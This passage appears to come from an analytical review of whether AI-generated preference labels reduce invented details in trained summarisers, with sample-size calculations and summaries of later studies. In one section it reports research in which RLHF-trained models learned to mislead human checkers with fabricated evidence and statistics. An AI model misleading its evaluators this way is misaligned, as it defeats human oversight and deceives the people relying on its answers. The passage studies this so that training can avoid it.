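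If the writer of a post never asked for advice, these questions are unsupported, like the plea for help in the human-trained summary about the heart problem. The paper prints only one of the seven posts, an abridged version of the one about the computer. The title of that post includes the question of who is right, so the question in its summary is supported. The other questions can't be checked from the paper.

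The AI-trained model may add questions because of the labeller's instructions, which say that a summary with good coverage should match the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice. A labeller that follows this closely might prefer a summary that ends with a question, even when the post doesn't ask one. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reward model, which learned from human labels, had a similar bias, so the habit would not be unique to AI labels.

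### The labeller's mistakes

Two of the labeller's explanations in the paper contain errors. One concerns a post by someone who had adopted kittens with a parasite and wanted the agency to refund the fee. The first candidate summary said the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia two days later, while the second said only that they had a parasite. PaLM 2 Large preferred the first and called it accurate.

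The researchers describe the mention of Giardia as a hallucination. If they are right, the labeller approved an added detail and rewarded the summary containing it, partly for better coverage. The labeller's explanation was generated with the same deterministic setting that the researchers used to produce the training labels.

But the mention of Giardia may not be a hallucination. Giardia is a parasite, and the post as printed starts partway through the story and refers to "the parasite" as if the writer had already introduced it. The missing opening could well have named it and said when the vet found it. If so, the labeller was right, not the researchers.

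They included the example to show what happens when the labeller's explanations are more random. In a second explanation, the labeller preferred the other summary on the false grounds that it mentioned Giardia. Averaging 16 randomly sampled explanations reduced agreement with human labels from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%.

The other faulty explanation concerns a man who felt insecure because his girlfriend had yet to start college. One summary clumsily attributed his insecurity to her "lack of college graduation". The labeller rejected that summary for saying she had graduated, when it said the opposite. The researchers point out this error. The other summary was clearer, so the labeller's choice was still reasonable even though it rested on a misreading.

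The summary the labeller preferred ends with "Am I being ridiculous?" This question isn't in the printed part of the post, but the post is again abridged, so it may be in the missing part. The labeller judged the summary accurate, and gave it 9 for accuracy when the instructions included a worked example.

Lee and colleagues chose these explanations to illustrate their prompts, so they can't be used to estimate the labeller's error rate. But they show that the labeller could still misread the post and the summaries when instructed to penalise unsupported statements.

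### What 70 examples can show

The published version of the paper reports a test of the two patterns, in which the two models' summaries of 70 examples were ranked blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence. There was no statistically significant difference between the models. This is better evidence than the three hand-picked cases, but so small a test could have detected only a very large difference.

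Suppose each example produces one winner for accuracy. If the models were equally accurate, each would win 35 of the 70 on average, and a split of 44 to 26 or wider would occur about 4% of the time. That is the narrowest split that meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, since a split of 43 to 27 or wider would occur about 7% of the time. A model would need a true win rate of about two thirds to have an 80% chance of winning at least 44.

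Invented details would rarely produce such a lopsided result, because most summaries don't contain one. At the earlier rates of 10% and 5%, the human-trained model would hallucinate about seven times in 70 posts and the AI-trained one three or four times. If the rankers picked at random whenever neither or both had hallucinated, the AI-trained model would win 52.5% of comparisons, and the test would give a significant result only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if the models were identical.

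Allowing ties would help only a little. The comparison would then depend on about ten posts, which would have to split at least 9 to 1. At these rates, they would split that way in the AI-trained model's favour about 12% of the time.

A direct count of summaries with hallucinations is easier to interpret. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' true hallucination rates. The number of summaries needed from each model, for an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level, is approximately

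n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For rates of 10% and 5%, the expression in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the denominator is 0.0025. This gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

| True hallucination rates | Summaries needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
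| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |

In every row, one model has twice the hallucination rate of the other, but the rarer the hallucinations, the larger the sample needed to detect that difference. With only 70 summaries from each model, a count would probably reveal a difference only if it were as large as 20% against 5%.

These figures hold only if the people counting make no mistakes and the models' errors are independent. If both models tend to hallucinate on the same difficult posts, comparing them post by post would require fewer summaries, but counting mistakes would increase the number needed.

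The 70-example test makes it unlikely that the human-trained model was less accurate on most posts, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of training produce equally faithful summaries. The paper's main evaluation covered about 2,000 sets of responses across all its tasks, so the researchers could have counted invented details by asking raters to mark them.

### Other differences between the two models

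Even a significant difference in hallucination rates would not prove that the labels had caused it, because the training differed in other ways.

The two reward models had different starting points in the published experiment, although the 2023 version describes starting them both from the fine-tuned summariser. The difference could matter for invented ages, because a model already trained to imitate Reddit users' own TL;DRs might be slower to learn that stating an age the post leaves out is a fault.

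The researchers also chose which saved version, or checkpoint, of each policy to evaluate based partly on a language model's judgement of the summaries, so AI feedback influenced the human-trained model too. Stiennon and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation showed that summaries can change a great deal as a policy moves away from the supervised model. If one policy's checkpoint came from later in that process, it could hallucinate more for that reason alone.

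Unlike the human labels, the AI labels also include a degree of confidence. If that confidence is lower than the level of agreement among the human labels, the AI-trained reward model will learn smaller score gaps between summaries. With the same KL penalty, reinforcement learning then amplifies every preference less. In the earlier calculation, a bonus of 0.1 for stating an age multiplied the odds of an age appearing by 6.7, whereas a bonus of 0.05 multiplies them by only 2.6. The AI-trained model could therefore invent fewer ages even if its labeller favoured them as often as people did. The paper doesn't compare the two reward models' score gaps, so this remains a possibility.

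The main comparison also involves one policy of each kind. Reinforcement learning is partly random, for example in which summaries the policy writes during training. Two policies trained on identical labels could therefore include invented details in summaries of different posts, and perhaps at different rates. Training several policies on each set of labels would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

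*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) raises a broader objection to such experiments. It finds that the reported gains from AI feedback may partly come from using a stronger model to label the preferences than to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If so, better examples might achieve much of the same improvement without preference training.

This suggests that the Reddit experiment lacked a control in which PaLM 2 Large wrote the reference summaries and the small model learned to imitate them. Those references would not include facts known only to the poster, so using them might remove some invented details before preference training began. The objection doesn't fully explain Lee and colleagues' results, though, because AI labels improved on supervised training even when the labeller was no larger than the policy.

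### Later comparisons

No published study appears to have directly replicated the original result by training summarisers on human and AI labels for the same pairs and then counting unsupported statements. That result is still the standard reference for AI feedback in summarisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also describes the two as comparable on this task.

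The nearest later experiment is by Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. They used Reddit TL;DR posts and OpenAI's human preferences, and measured faithfulness with AlignScore, one of the small trained detectors. Their alternative to human labels was a simple rule, with no AI judge. The fine-tuned summariser wrote two summaries of each post, one by beam search, which keeps several likely continuations and looks for the most probable overall, and one by random sampling. The beam-search summary always counted as preferred and the other as rejected.

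The table gives AlignScore results out of 100 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The columns show two ways of generating the final summaries. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Most probable next token | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| Human preferences, PPO | 75.9 | 83.1 |
| Human preferences, DPO | 82.6 | 88.1 |
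| Automatically built pairs, DPO | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Both models trained on human preferences scored below the supervised model, while the one trained without them scored above it. This fits the suspicion that human labels don't reliably discourage invented details. However, those two models learned from the same preference data but differed by five to seven points, so the training method, or how developers applied it, evidently mattered a great deal. Choi and colleagues took the PPO model from a public collection, so they didn't control how it was trained.

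The model may also have improved its score on the automatic pairs by avoiding nonsense and keeping to the post's own phrases, rather than by learning to check facts. For GPT-J, Choi and colleagues sampled the rejected summaries at a temperature of 5, which makes unlikely words far more common. If the model would normally favour one word over another by 100 to 1, this temperature reduces the ratio to about 2.5 to 1, so many of the rejected summaries must have been close to gibberish. Beam search, meanwhile, tends to stay close to the source's wording. Ziegler and colleagues' early model similarly became accurate by copying.

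The results varied between models. With the next-token method, the same technique raised Mistral 7B's score on Reddit posts from 82.7 to 89.4, but Llama 2's only from 77.7 to 78.0. GPT-J was the only model on which Choi and colleagues compared the technique with human preferences.

The experiment shows that two summarisers can be preferred about equally often but differ in measured faithfulness. In 5,962 comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the automatic-pairs model's summary over the human-preference DPO model's 50.3% of the time. In the same setting, the automatic-pairs model had an AlignScore of 86.8 and the DPO model 82.6. The summarisers with equal win rates in Lee and colleagues' experiment could have a similar gap in faithfulness, in either direction.

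Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, compared human and AI faithfulness labels for training a detector rather than a summariser. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on human labels marking which summary sentences contained factual errors, and another on labels from the larger Llama 3 70B. On summaries that people had labelled, the detector trained on human labels had a balanced accuracy of 69.8%, and the one trained on AI labels had 73.4%. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 57.4%.

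The AI-trained detector learned from labels for 102,640 summaries, compared with 5,853 for the human-trained one. The AI labels also included reasons and types of error, while the human labels marked only whether a sentence was wrong. Oh and colleagues estimate that one human label was worth about five AI labels. With an eighth of the AI data, or about 12,800 summaries, the AI-trained detector scored 68.6%, slightly below the human-trained one. Its advantage therefore came from the quantity and detail of its labels, which a developer can afford because AI labels are cheap. Lee and colleagues did not use this advantage, because they trained both of their reward models on labels for the same pairs.

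The AI-trained detector was still poor at identifying added details. When a sentence contained information from outside the source, the detector classified the error correctly 28.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for errors about people or things. These figures understate how often it detected a problem, because it can correctly flag a sentence but give the wrong error type.

*HRLAIF* (2024) warns that training on AI labels may not reduce hallucinations (which it calls "illusions") and could even increase them. It argues that an AI labeller cannot check every detail of a response, and that a reward model trained on the labeller's choices inherits this weakness. The paper studied answers to a wide range of requests and found that ordinary AI-labelled training increased people's preference for a model's answers but somewhat reduced their quality. It does not support its warning with a count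 of hallucinations in summaries.

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers on AI feedback that explicitly covered faithfulness. They compared different kinds of AI feedback, so their results are more useful for deciding how to design the labels than whether to replace human labellers.

Much of the material for a direct test is already public. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) provides open code that reproduces OpenAI's human-labelled training on the same Reddit task. Researchers could relabel OpenAI's preference pairs with a language model, then train one reward model on each set of labels from the same starting point. They would need to train several policies with each reward model. People who don't know which labels each policy learned from would then check at least a few hundred of its summaries against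 the posts.

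## Who notices an invented detail, a human rater or a model?

Nobody has directly tested whether AI labels reduce hallucination. The argument that they do is that people overlook invented details when they compare summaries, whereas a language model detects them, so a summariser trained on the model's choices learns to invent less.

Invented details take more work to check than most errors. If a summary swaps two names, a labeller who remembers the right sentence of the post can spot the mistake. But if it adds "I'm 20 years old" to a post that never gives an age, the labeller has to read the whole post to be sure the detail isn't there. A language model can read the post quickly. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a study of summaries of medical records, OpenAI's o3-mini took an average of 22 seconds to evaluate a summary, compared with 600 seconds for human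 evaluators. Even after reading every word, though, a model may miss the error or prefer the summary for other reasons.

### What people miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) covers three writing tasks: summarising news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. Crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including inconsistency, which means misrepresenting or changing information from the request. In a summary, that is roughly a hallucination. Other crowdworkers gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own criteria.

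The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to do the task lowered it most, while inconsistency and factual errors had much smaller effects. A reward model trained on such scores would penalise hallucination only weakly.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in different tones. The researchers checked about 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused the task.

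| Tone | Inconsistent, according to crowdworkers | Inconsistent, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported inconsistency about a third as often as the researchers in outputs with a normal tone, and about a seventh as often in assertive ones. This is worrying for summaries, which usually state invented details, such as an age, as confidently as everything else. However, the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each tone, and they knew what they were looking for. The figures also combine all three tasks, so the gap for news summaries alone could be larger or smaller.

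When crowdworkers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely. Developers might therefore get human labels that penalise hallucinations more heavily just by asking people to check for them first.

Raters may be especially forgiving of small errors about people. In *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models*, Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 286 summaries of conversations. Raters also marked whether each summary contained phrases unrelated to the conversation (the study's definition of hallucination), credited something to the wrong speaker or got someone's gender wrong. The correlation with the overall rating was −0.71 for hallucination, −0.31 for the wrong speaker and −0.18 for the wrong gender.

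Of these errors, a wrong gender is the most like an invented age, because in both cases the model has assumed something plausible about a person. A rare error produces a weak correlation even when raters punish it heavily, so the raters may have minded wrong genders more than the correlation of −0.18 suggests. The researchers consider the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

People also miss errors when faithfulness is all they have to judge. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful even though all five model judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reread 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful, though some of these were stray text from news websites rather than invented facts.

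### When training makes errors more convincing

Training on human preferences can also make errors harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using question answering and programming rather than summarisation. In the question-answering task, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. They then gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

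After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but the readers agreed with it more often. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a different reward model, based on votes from the website Chatbot Arena, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

The model invented evidence both before and after training. Some of the earlier evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, but readers found the evidence it invented afterwards more convincing. In one case, the trained model used made-up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and a reader cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

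Raters checking summaries of Reddit posts would have an easier job. Wen and colleagues' passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so a rater would have to read at about five times the normal speed to finish one in three minutes. Posts in the TL;DR dataset have at most 512 tokens, which most people can read in under two minutes, so the effect could be much weaker on them.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded for correct answers instead of convincing ones. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled readers far less often. This suggests that flawed human judgements caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself, and that better labels could help. But those rewards came from an answer key, and an AI labeller would make mistakes.

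### Do models notice more?

Airbnb has published one of the few direct comparisons of people and a model judging the same summaries. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and human annotators checked model-written notes on 522 customer-support cases, using the same yes-or-no criteria. Each human verdict was the majority of three passes, and an expert auditor supplied the correct labels.

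| Truthfulness of the notes | GPT-4o | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 73% | 46% |
| Share of flags that were right | 41% | 33% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 92.9% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than the human annotators did and was about 15 times faster. But the published rates imply that only about 25 of the notes were untruthful. GPT-4o caught about 19 of these and the annotators about 12. With so few errors, the size of the difference is uncertain. Overall accuracy doesn't show which was better at finding errors, because marking every note as truthful would have been right about 95% of the time.

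Results in radiology were less favourable. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six open models rated hallucinations in summaries, and their ratings had low consistency with radiologists', between 0.37 and 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist. Describing every point of the rating scale in the instructions helped some models and hurt others. In the study of medical records, o3-mini's ratings agreed closely with experts', at 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But those ratings covered the general quality of a summary, and a model could match experts on that without being good at finding invented details.

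People and models both struggle to mark the exact words that are wrong. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared the marks of two human annotators with GPT-4o's. On the more lenient of its two measures, the annotators' marks overlapped with each other's at an F1 of 0.28 to 0.34, and GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the annotators' at 0.19 to 0.29. GPT-4o also marked far more passages than either annotator, which could mean it was more thorough or raised more false alarms.

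The same model may also give a different verdict when asked again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that taking the majority verdict from three runs raised the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1's faithfulness judgements from 59.1% to 61.4%. How well a model could replace a human judge varied greatly between datasets, though newer and larger models generally did better.

How often a model agrees with people is an unreliable measure of its carefulness, because the result depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the SummEval news summaries, which both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did, so the low correlation does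 not show that the model judged badly. For the same reason, we can't tell from the 78% agreement between Lee and colleagues' AI labeller and the human labels which of them missed more invented details.

### Noticing an error and still preferring the summary

Even a labeller that notices an invented detail may choose the summary that contains it. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much judges care about errors, using answers to 40 general questions rather than summaries. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, varying length, number of factual errors and quality of English. The minor factual errors were mainly made-up names and wrong numbers, much like the details summarisers invent. One answer about stress, for instance, recommended meditation with a professional called John Zen.

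Crowdworkers, experts and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 1, then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are higher for answers that win more often. The table compares long answers containing about three minor errors with correct answers half as long.

| Judge | What it compared | Long answer with errors | Short correct answer |
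|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Overall quality | 1032 | 970 |
| Experts | Overall quality | 1024 | 1029 |
| GPT-4 | Overall quality | 1206 | 1096 |
| Claude 1 | Overall quality | 1182 | 1052 |
| Crowdworkers | Accuracy only | 1036 | 963 |
| Experts | Accuracy only | 1044 | 1040 |
| GPT-4 | Accuracy only | 993 | 1158 |

GPT-4's ratings of overall quality imply that the long answer with errors would beat the short correct one 65% of the time. Its ratings of accuracy alone imply that the correct answer would win 72% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore often tell which answer was more accurate, but it gave more weight to length and detail. In some of its written explanations, it pointed out major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

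Asking the crowdworkers specifically about accuracy did not help, because they still rated the long answers higher. Experts did better, but they still rated the two kinds of answer about equally.

These judges date from 2023, and newer models probably recognise more errors. But the result also depends on what the judge is asked. Lee and colleagues asked their labeller for a single overall preference. Wu and Aji did the same in their overall comparison, where the instructions combined accuracy with helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. A labeller could recognise an invented age and still prefer the summary because it covers more of the post.

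*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that other researchers have also found that model judges tend to favour long sentences. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) studied news summaries and found signs that models also favour text they recognise as their own. In one set of results, a model trained on 500 examples of telling its own summaries from others' scored 0.90 for both self-recognition and self-preference. After two training examples, the scores were 0.63 and 0.62.

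Not every model favours its own summaries. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other models did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in the one model it tested, whose scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores. The summaries in that test were similar in length, so a preference for long summaries could not be mistaken for self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* notes that a model may also prefer its own text because that text is better.

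Self-preference is unlikely to have affected Lee and colleagues' main experiment, because their labeller was a Google model and the summaries it compared came from OpenAI's dataset. Self-preference could matter more when a developer uses the same model to write and label the summaries. If a model invents the detail that the poster is 20 because that age seems likely from the post, it may accept the detail as a labeller for the same reason, although none of these studies tested that.

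### Combining people and models

A model can assist the human labeller, rather than replace them, by pointing out possible errors to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as the setting of a story. They trained a model to criticise summaries and showed labellers up to eight of its criticisms at a time. The labellers had no time limit and could accept, edit or ignore each criticism.

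One summary of a news article included the claim that Los Angeles was using a Navy medical ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots. The model generated a criticism that this claim was not in the article. Such an absence is tedious for a person to confirm, and a human judge marked the criticism as helpful.

The researchers had people write summaries with deliberate, hard-to-spot flaws. Labellers found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% with the model's help. In summaries written by a model, they found at least one flaw in 54% without help and 78% with it. Criticisms made with help were about as likely to be valid, since the people who had planted the flaws accepted 71% of them, compared with 73% of those made without help.

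However, most of the extra criticisms were about missing information, and those about accuracy increased only modestly. Even with the model's help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. When they had to choose between two summaries, as in preference training, the model's criticisms improved their accuracy by no more than chance could explain. Criticisms written by people did improve it, so better criticisms from newer models might too.

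Newer projects divide the work between people and models in different ways. Ding and colleagues had two people label each summary sentence, then used four language models to look for mistakes. The annotators reviewed any label that a model disagreed with. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preferences for general chatbot answers, let its annotators consult search engines and language models while they checked. It also describes using models to check pairs of answers in advance when the better one was a matter of fact.

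It is cheaper to have a model label everything and have people review only its low-confidence labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which this cut costs by 50% to 96%. But this method can miss invented details, because a model that overlooks an invented age may label the summary accurate with high confidence, and no person will then review it. People who do review a model's labels also tend to defer to them, so the 2026 paper shows its reviewers two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion they could simply approve.

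### From better labels to fewer invented details

There is good evidence that people miss unsupported statements, but training can discourage invented details even if labellers don't catch every one. In the earlier calculation, training makes invented ages rarer as long as more than one in six labellers notice them.

Hosking and colleagues' results fall on both sides of that threshold. If a third of labellers notice the invented age, as the figures for normal outputs suggest, its probability at the optimum falls from 2% to 0.05%. If only about 13% notice, as with assertive outputs, it rises to about 4%. The crowdworkers in that experiment were looking for errors, so people giving a general preference would probably notice fewer.

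In this calculation, replacing human labellers with more careful models makes the most difference when the humans notice very few invented details. At Airbnb, the annotators found 46% of errors and GPT-4o found 73%. Both rates are far above one in six, so training on either set of labels would strongly discourage invented details. Much the same may be true of labels from trained people who read short Reddit posts.

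The calculation also assumes that labellers who notice an invented age usually reject the summary. GPT-4's preference for long answers with errors makes this doubtful for models that give a single overall preference. If a labeller still chose the summary with the invented age 52% of the time after noticing it, training on its labels would not remove such details, however carefully it read.

None of these comparisons trained one summariser on human labels and another on AI labels, so they don't test the last step of the argument. A model's mistakes could also do more harm in training than the same number of human mistakes. Different people tend to overlook different things, so some of their mistakes cancel out over thousands of labels. But if a single model labels every pair and consistently favours summaries that state an age, the reward model can learn that preference.

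## What happens when the AI labeller is told to check the source?

The AI labeller in Lee and colleagues' experiment only had to choose the better of two summaries. Researchers can also ask a labeller which statements in a summary the source supports. It then only has to decide whether the post supports a statement such as "I'm 20 years old". Training on the results of these checks has usually made summaries more faithful. In a 2026 study of hospital records, it cut the number of errors that clinicians found from 29 to 15.

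### Training on corrected summaries

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used language models to turn doctors' accounts of hospital stays into plain summaries for patients. They built their training pairs in four steps:

1. The model summarises the doctors' notes.
2. A detector marks anything in the summary that the notes do not support.
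3. The model rewrites the summary to fix the marked passages. The detector then checks the new version, and this repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.
4. The revised summary becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, and the original becomes the rejected one.

The trained model no longer needs the detector when it writes new summaries.

The researchers tried two detectors. One was MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms and links them to standard vocabularies, so it can flag a condition that does not appear in the notes. The other was a language model told to mark unsupported text. The best model was trained on MedCAT's flags, so the main result shows what automatic source-checking can achieve when a specialised tool does it, rather than a general AI labeller.

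For Llama 3.1 8B, two clinicians separately marked the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it, and the team then resolved their disagreements. In the table, "added details" combines nine kinds of unsupported statement, such as conditions, medications and times.

| Method | Added details | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Imitating clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
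| Revising without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revising with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revising with the language-model detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training on the corrections | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training removed two thirds of the added details but none of the contradictions. A model can avoid adding details by leaving out doubtful drugs or diagnoses, but to avoid contradictions it has to read the notes correctly. The trained model may have learned mainly to be cautious about specifics, though the researchers did not test this. The clinicians' average relevance score rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so the model doesn't seem to have dropped much important information.

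Imitating clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors, and the whole increase came from added details. This fits Hegselmann and colleagues' earlier finding that doctors' summaries contain many facts missing from the notes.

Asking the model to revise its draft without marking any errors did not help overall. Contradictions fell from 8 to 2, but added details rose from 21 to 29, perhaps partly because the model was also told to add important facts that its draft had missed. The versions with a detector had the same instruction and still ended with fewer errors, so marking the errors evidently helped.

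These counts come from few summaries. The paper doesn't give the number, but its benchmark, from Hegselmann and colleagues, has 20 cases. If each case had one summary, the average fell from 1.45 errors to 0.75. If errors occurred independently, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 29 to 15 about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 21 to 7 about 1% of the time. But errors cluster in particular summaries, which makes the result less certain. The researchers also report only the best of their trained versions, and picking the best of several on so few cases tends to overstate how well it performs.

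The effect varied between models. Llama 3.2 3B went from 26 errors to 13, but Gemma 3 4B, which had fewer errors to remove, went only from 15 to 13. For these two models, a single clinician counted the errors and language models scored the quality of the writing. All three trained models ended with between 13 and 15 errors, perhaps because the detector misses the kinds that remained.

GPT-5 made 36 errors with prompting alone, more than Llama 3.1 8B, although the clinicians scored its summaries higher for relevance. Its summaries may have been longer, but Seethakantha and colleagues do not report their length. They also did not train a model on human preferences, or on an AI labeller's overall preferences, so their experiment cannot show whether either would have done as well.

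### Checking sentences instead of scoring summaries

Song and colleagues tested how much the labeller's question matters. They collected summaries of 14,000 documents by 13 models and had language models label them in four ways:

- Llama 3 8B gave each summary an overall score from 1 to 5.
- The larger Llama 3 70B gave each summary an overall score from 1 to 5.
- Llama 3 70B gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and concision.
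- Llama 3 70B checked each sentence against the source and each key fact against the summary, which produced percentages for the same three qualities.

The researchers built 92,000 preference pairs from each set of labels and used them to train a copy of Llama 3 8B with DPO. The preferred summary had to score at least 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the rejected one at least a point, or 20 percentage points, lower. When a summary had three scores, they used the average. People then checked 70 summaries by each model, with three annotators for each task.

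| Labels used in training | Sentences the source supports | Key facts included | Sentences that convey a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Overall score, small labeller | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| Overall score, large labeller | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three scores, large labeller | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Sentence and fact checks, large labeller | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

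Having the labeller check each sentence against the source produced the most faithful summaries. After training, 2% of sentences were unsupported, down from nearly 10%. The summaries also included more of the key facts, so the improvement did not come from leaving information out.

An overall score from the large labeller seems to have helped as well, which somewhat supports the original idea that ordinary AI preferences can reduce hallucination. Scores from the small labeller, which was the same size as the model in training, had the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues found that people liked summaries from a policy trained with a labeller of its own size, but nobody checked whether those summaries were faithful. With only 70 summaries per model, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

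Asking for three scores instead of one brought no clear benefit, probably because Llama 3 70B gave nearly every summary by a large language model at least 4 out of 5 either way. As a result, modern models wrote about 94% of the preferred summaries, while older systems wrote 74% to 81% of the rejected ones. Training on such pairs teaches a model to write like a modern language model, which it already does. The pairs depended more on what the summaries got right or wrong when the labeller checked individual sentences. Older systems then wrote 19% of the preferred summaries, and modern models wrote 69% of the rejected ones.

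Song and colleagues also ran one of the few comparisons with human labels. They trained the same model on about 1,000 pairs from a dataset in which people had judged faithfulness, completeness and concision. The average of the three qualities, as scored by an automatic evaluation, rose from 63.2% to 66.6%. Training on 5,000 pairs from the AI sentence checks instead raised it to 70.2%. The published averages imply that faithfulness alone rose from 86% to about 87% with human labels and 91% with AI labels. But there were five times as many AI labels, and they covered different summaries. The advantage may come from quantity, as with the detectors that Oh and colleagues trained.

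Good labels can also fail to make summaries more faithful. When the researchers trained a reward model on the sentence checks and then used reinforcement learning, faithfulness fell from 86.4% to 84.2% in the automatic evaluation, whereas DPO raised it to 93.1%. They suspect that the reward model could not reproduce the labeller's judgements. Lee and colleagues' main experiment also relied on a reward model, so telling their labeller to check every sentence might not have been enough.

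DPO lowers the probability of a rejected summary as a whole, including the parts that are right. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained against the exact words a labeller had marked. The labeller, GPT-4o, looked for unsupported spans in about 112,000 summaries that four small models had written of news articles and chats. Even in summaries with errors, it marked only 8% to 43% of the text on average, depending on the model and dataset.

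The most effective of their three methods adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Another method adds log p. Both terms get smaller as the word becomes less likely, but log p has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering p even when it is almost zero. The term −log(1 − p) levels off at zero, so training stops lowering p. This may be why Huang and colleagues found the first method the most stable.

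In one chat, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he asks her to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. After training with −log(1 − p) to make marked words less likely, it wrote that he had asked for it. All three methods scored better than training on faithful summaries alone, but only on automatic measures, one of which also used GPT-4o.

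### Fewer errors or fewer details?

A model can avoid unsupported statements by saying very little or by copying the source. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, studied this trade-off using BBC articles from XSum. Their reward came from an entailment model, which estimates the probability q that the article implies the whole summary. The policy received

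(1 − α) log q − α log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where α sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. This has the same form as Lee and colleagues' objective, with log q in place of the reward model's score. The best possible policy is therefore

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · q^((1 − α)/α)

With α = 0.1, the exponent is 9. Suppose the entailment model gives a summary a q of 0.9 if it leaves out an invented age and 0.5 if it includes it. Training would then divide the odds of including the age by about 200. With α = 0.2, the exponent is 4 and training would divide the odds by about 10.

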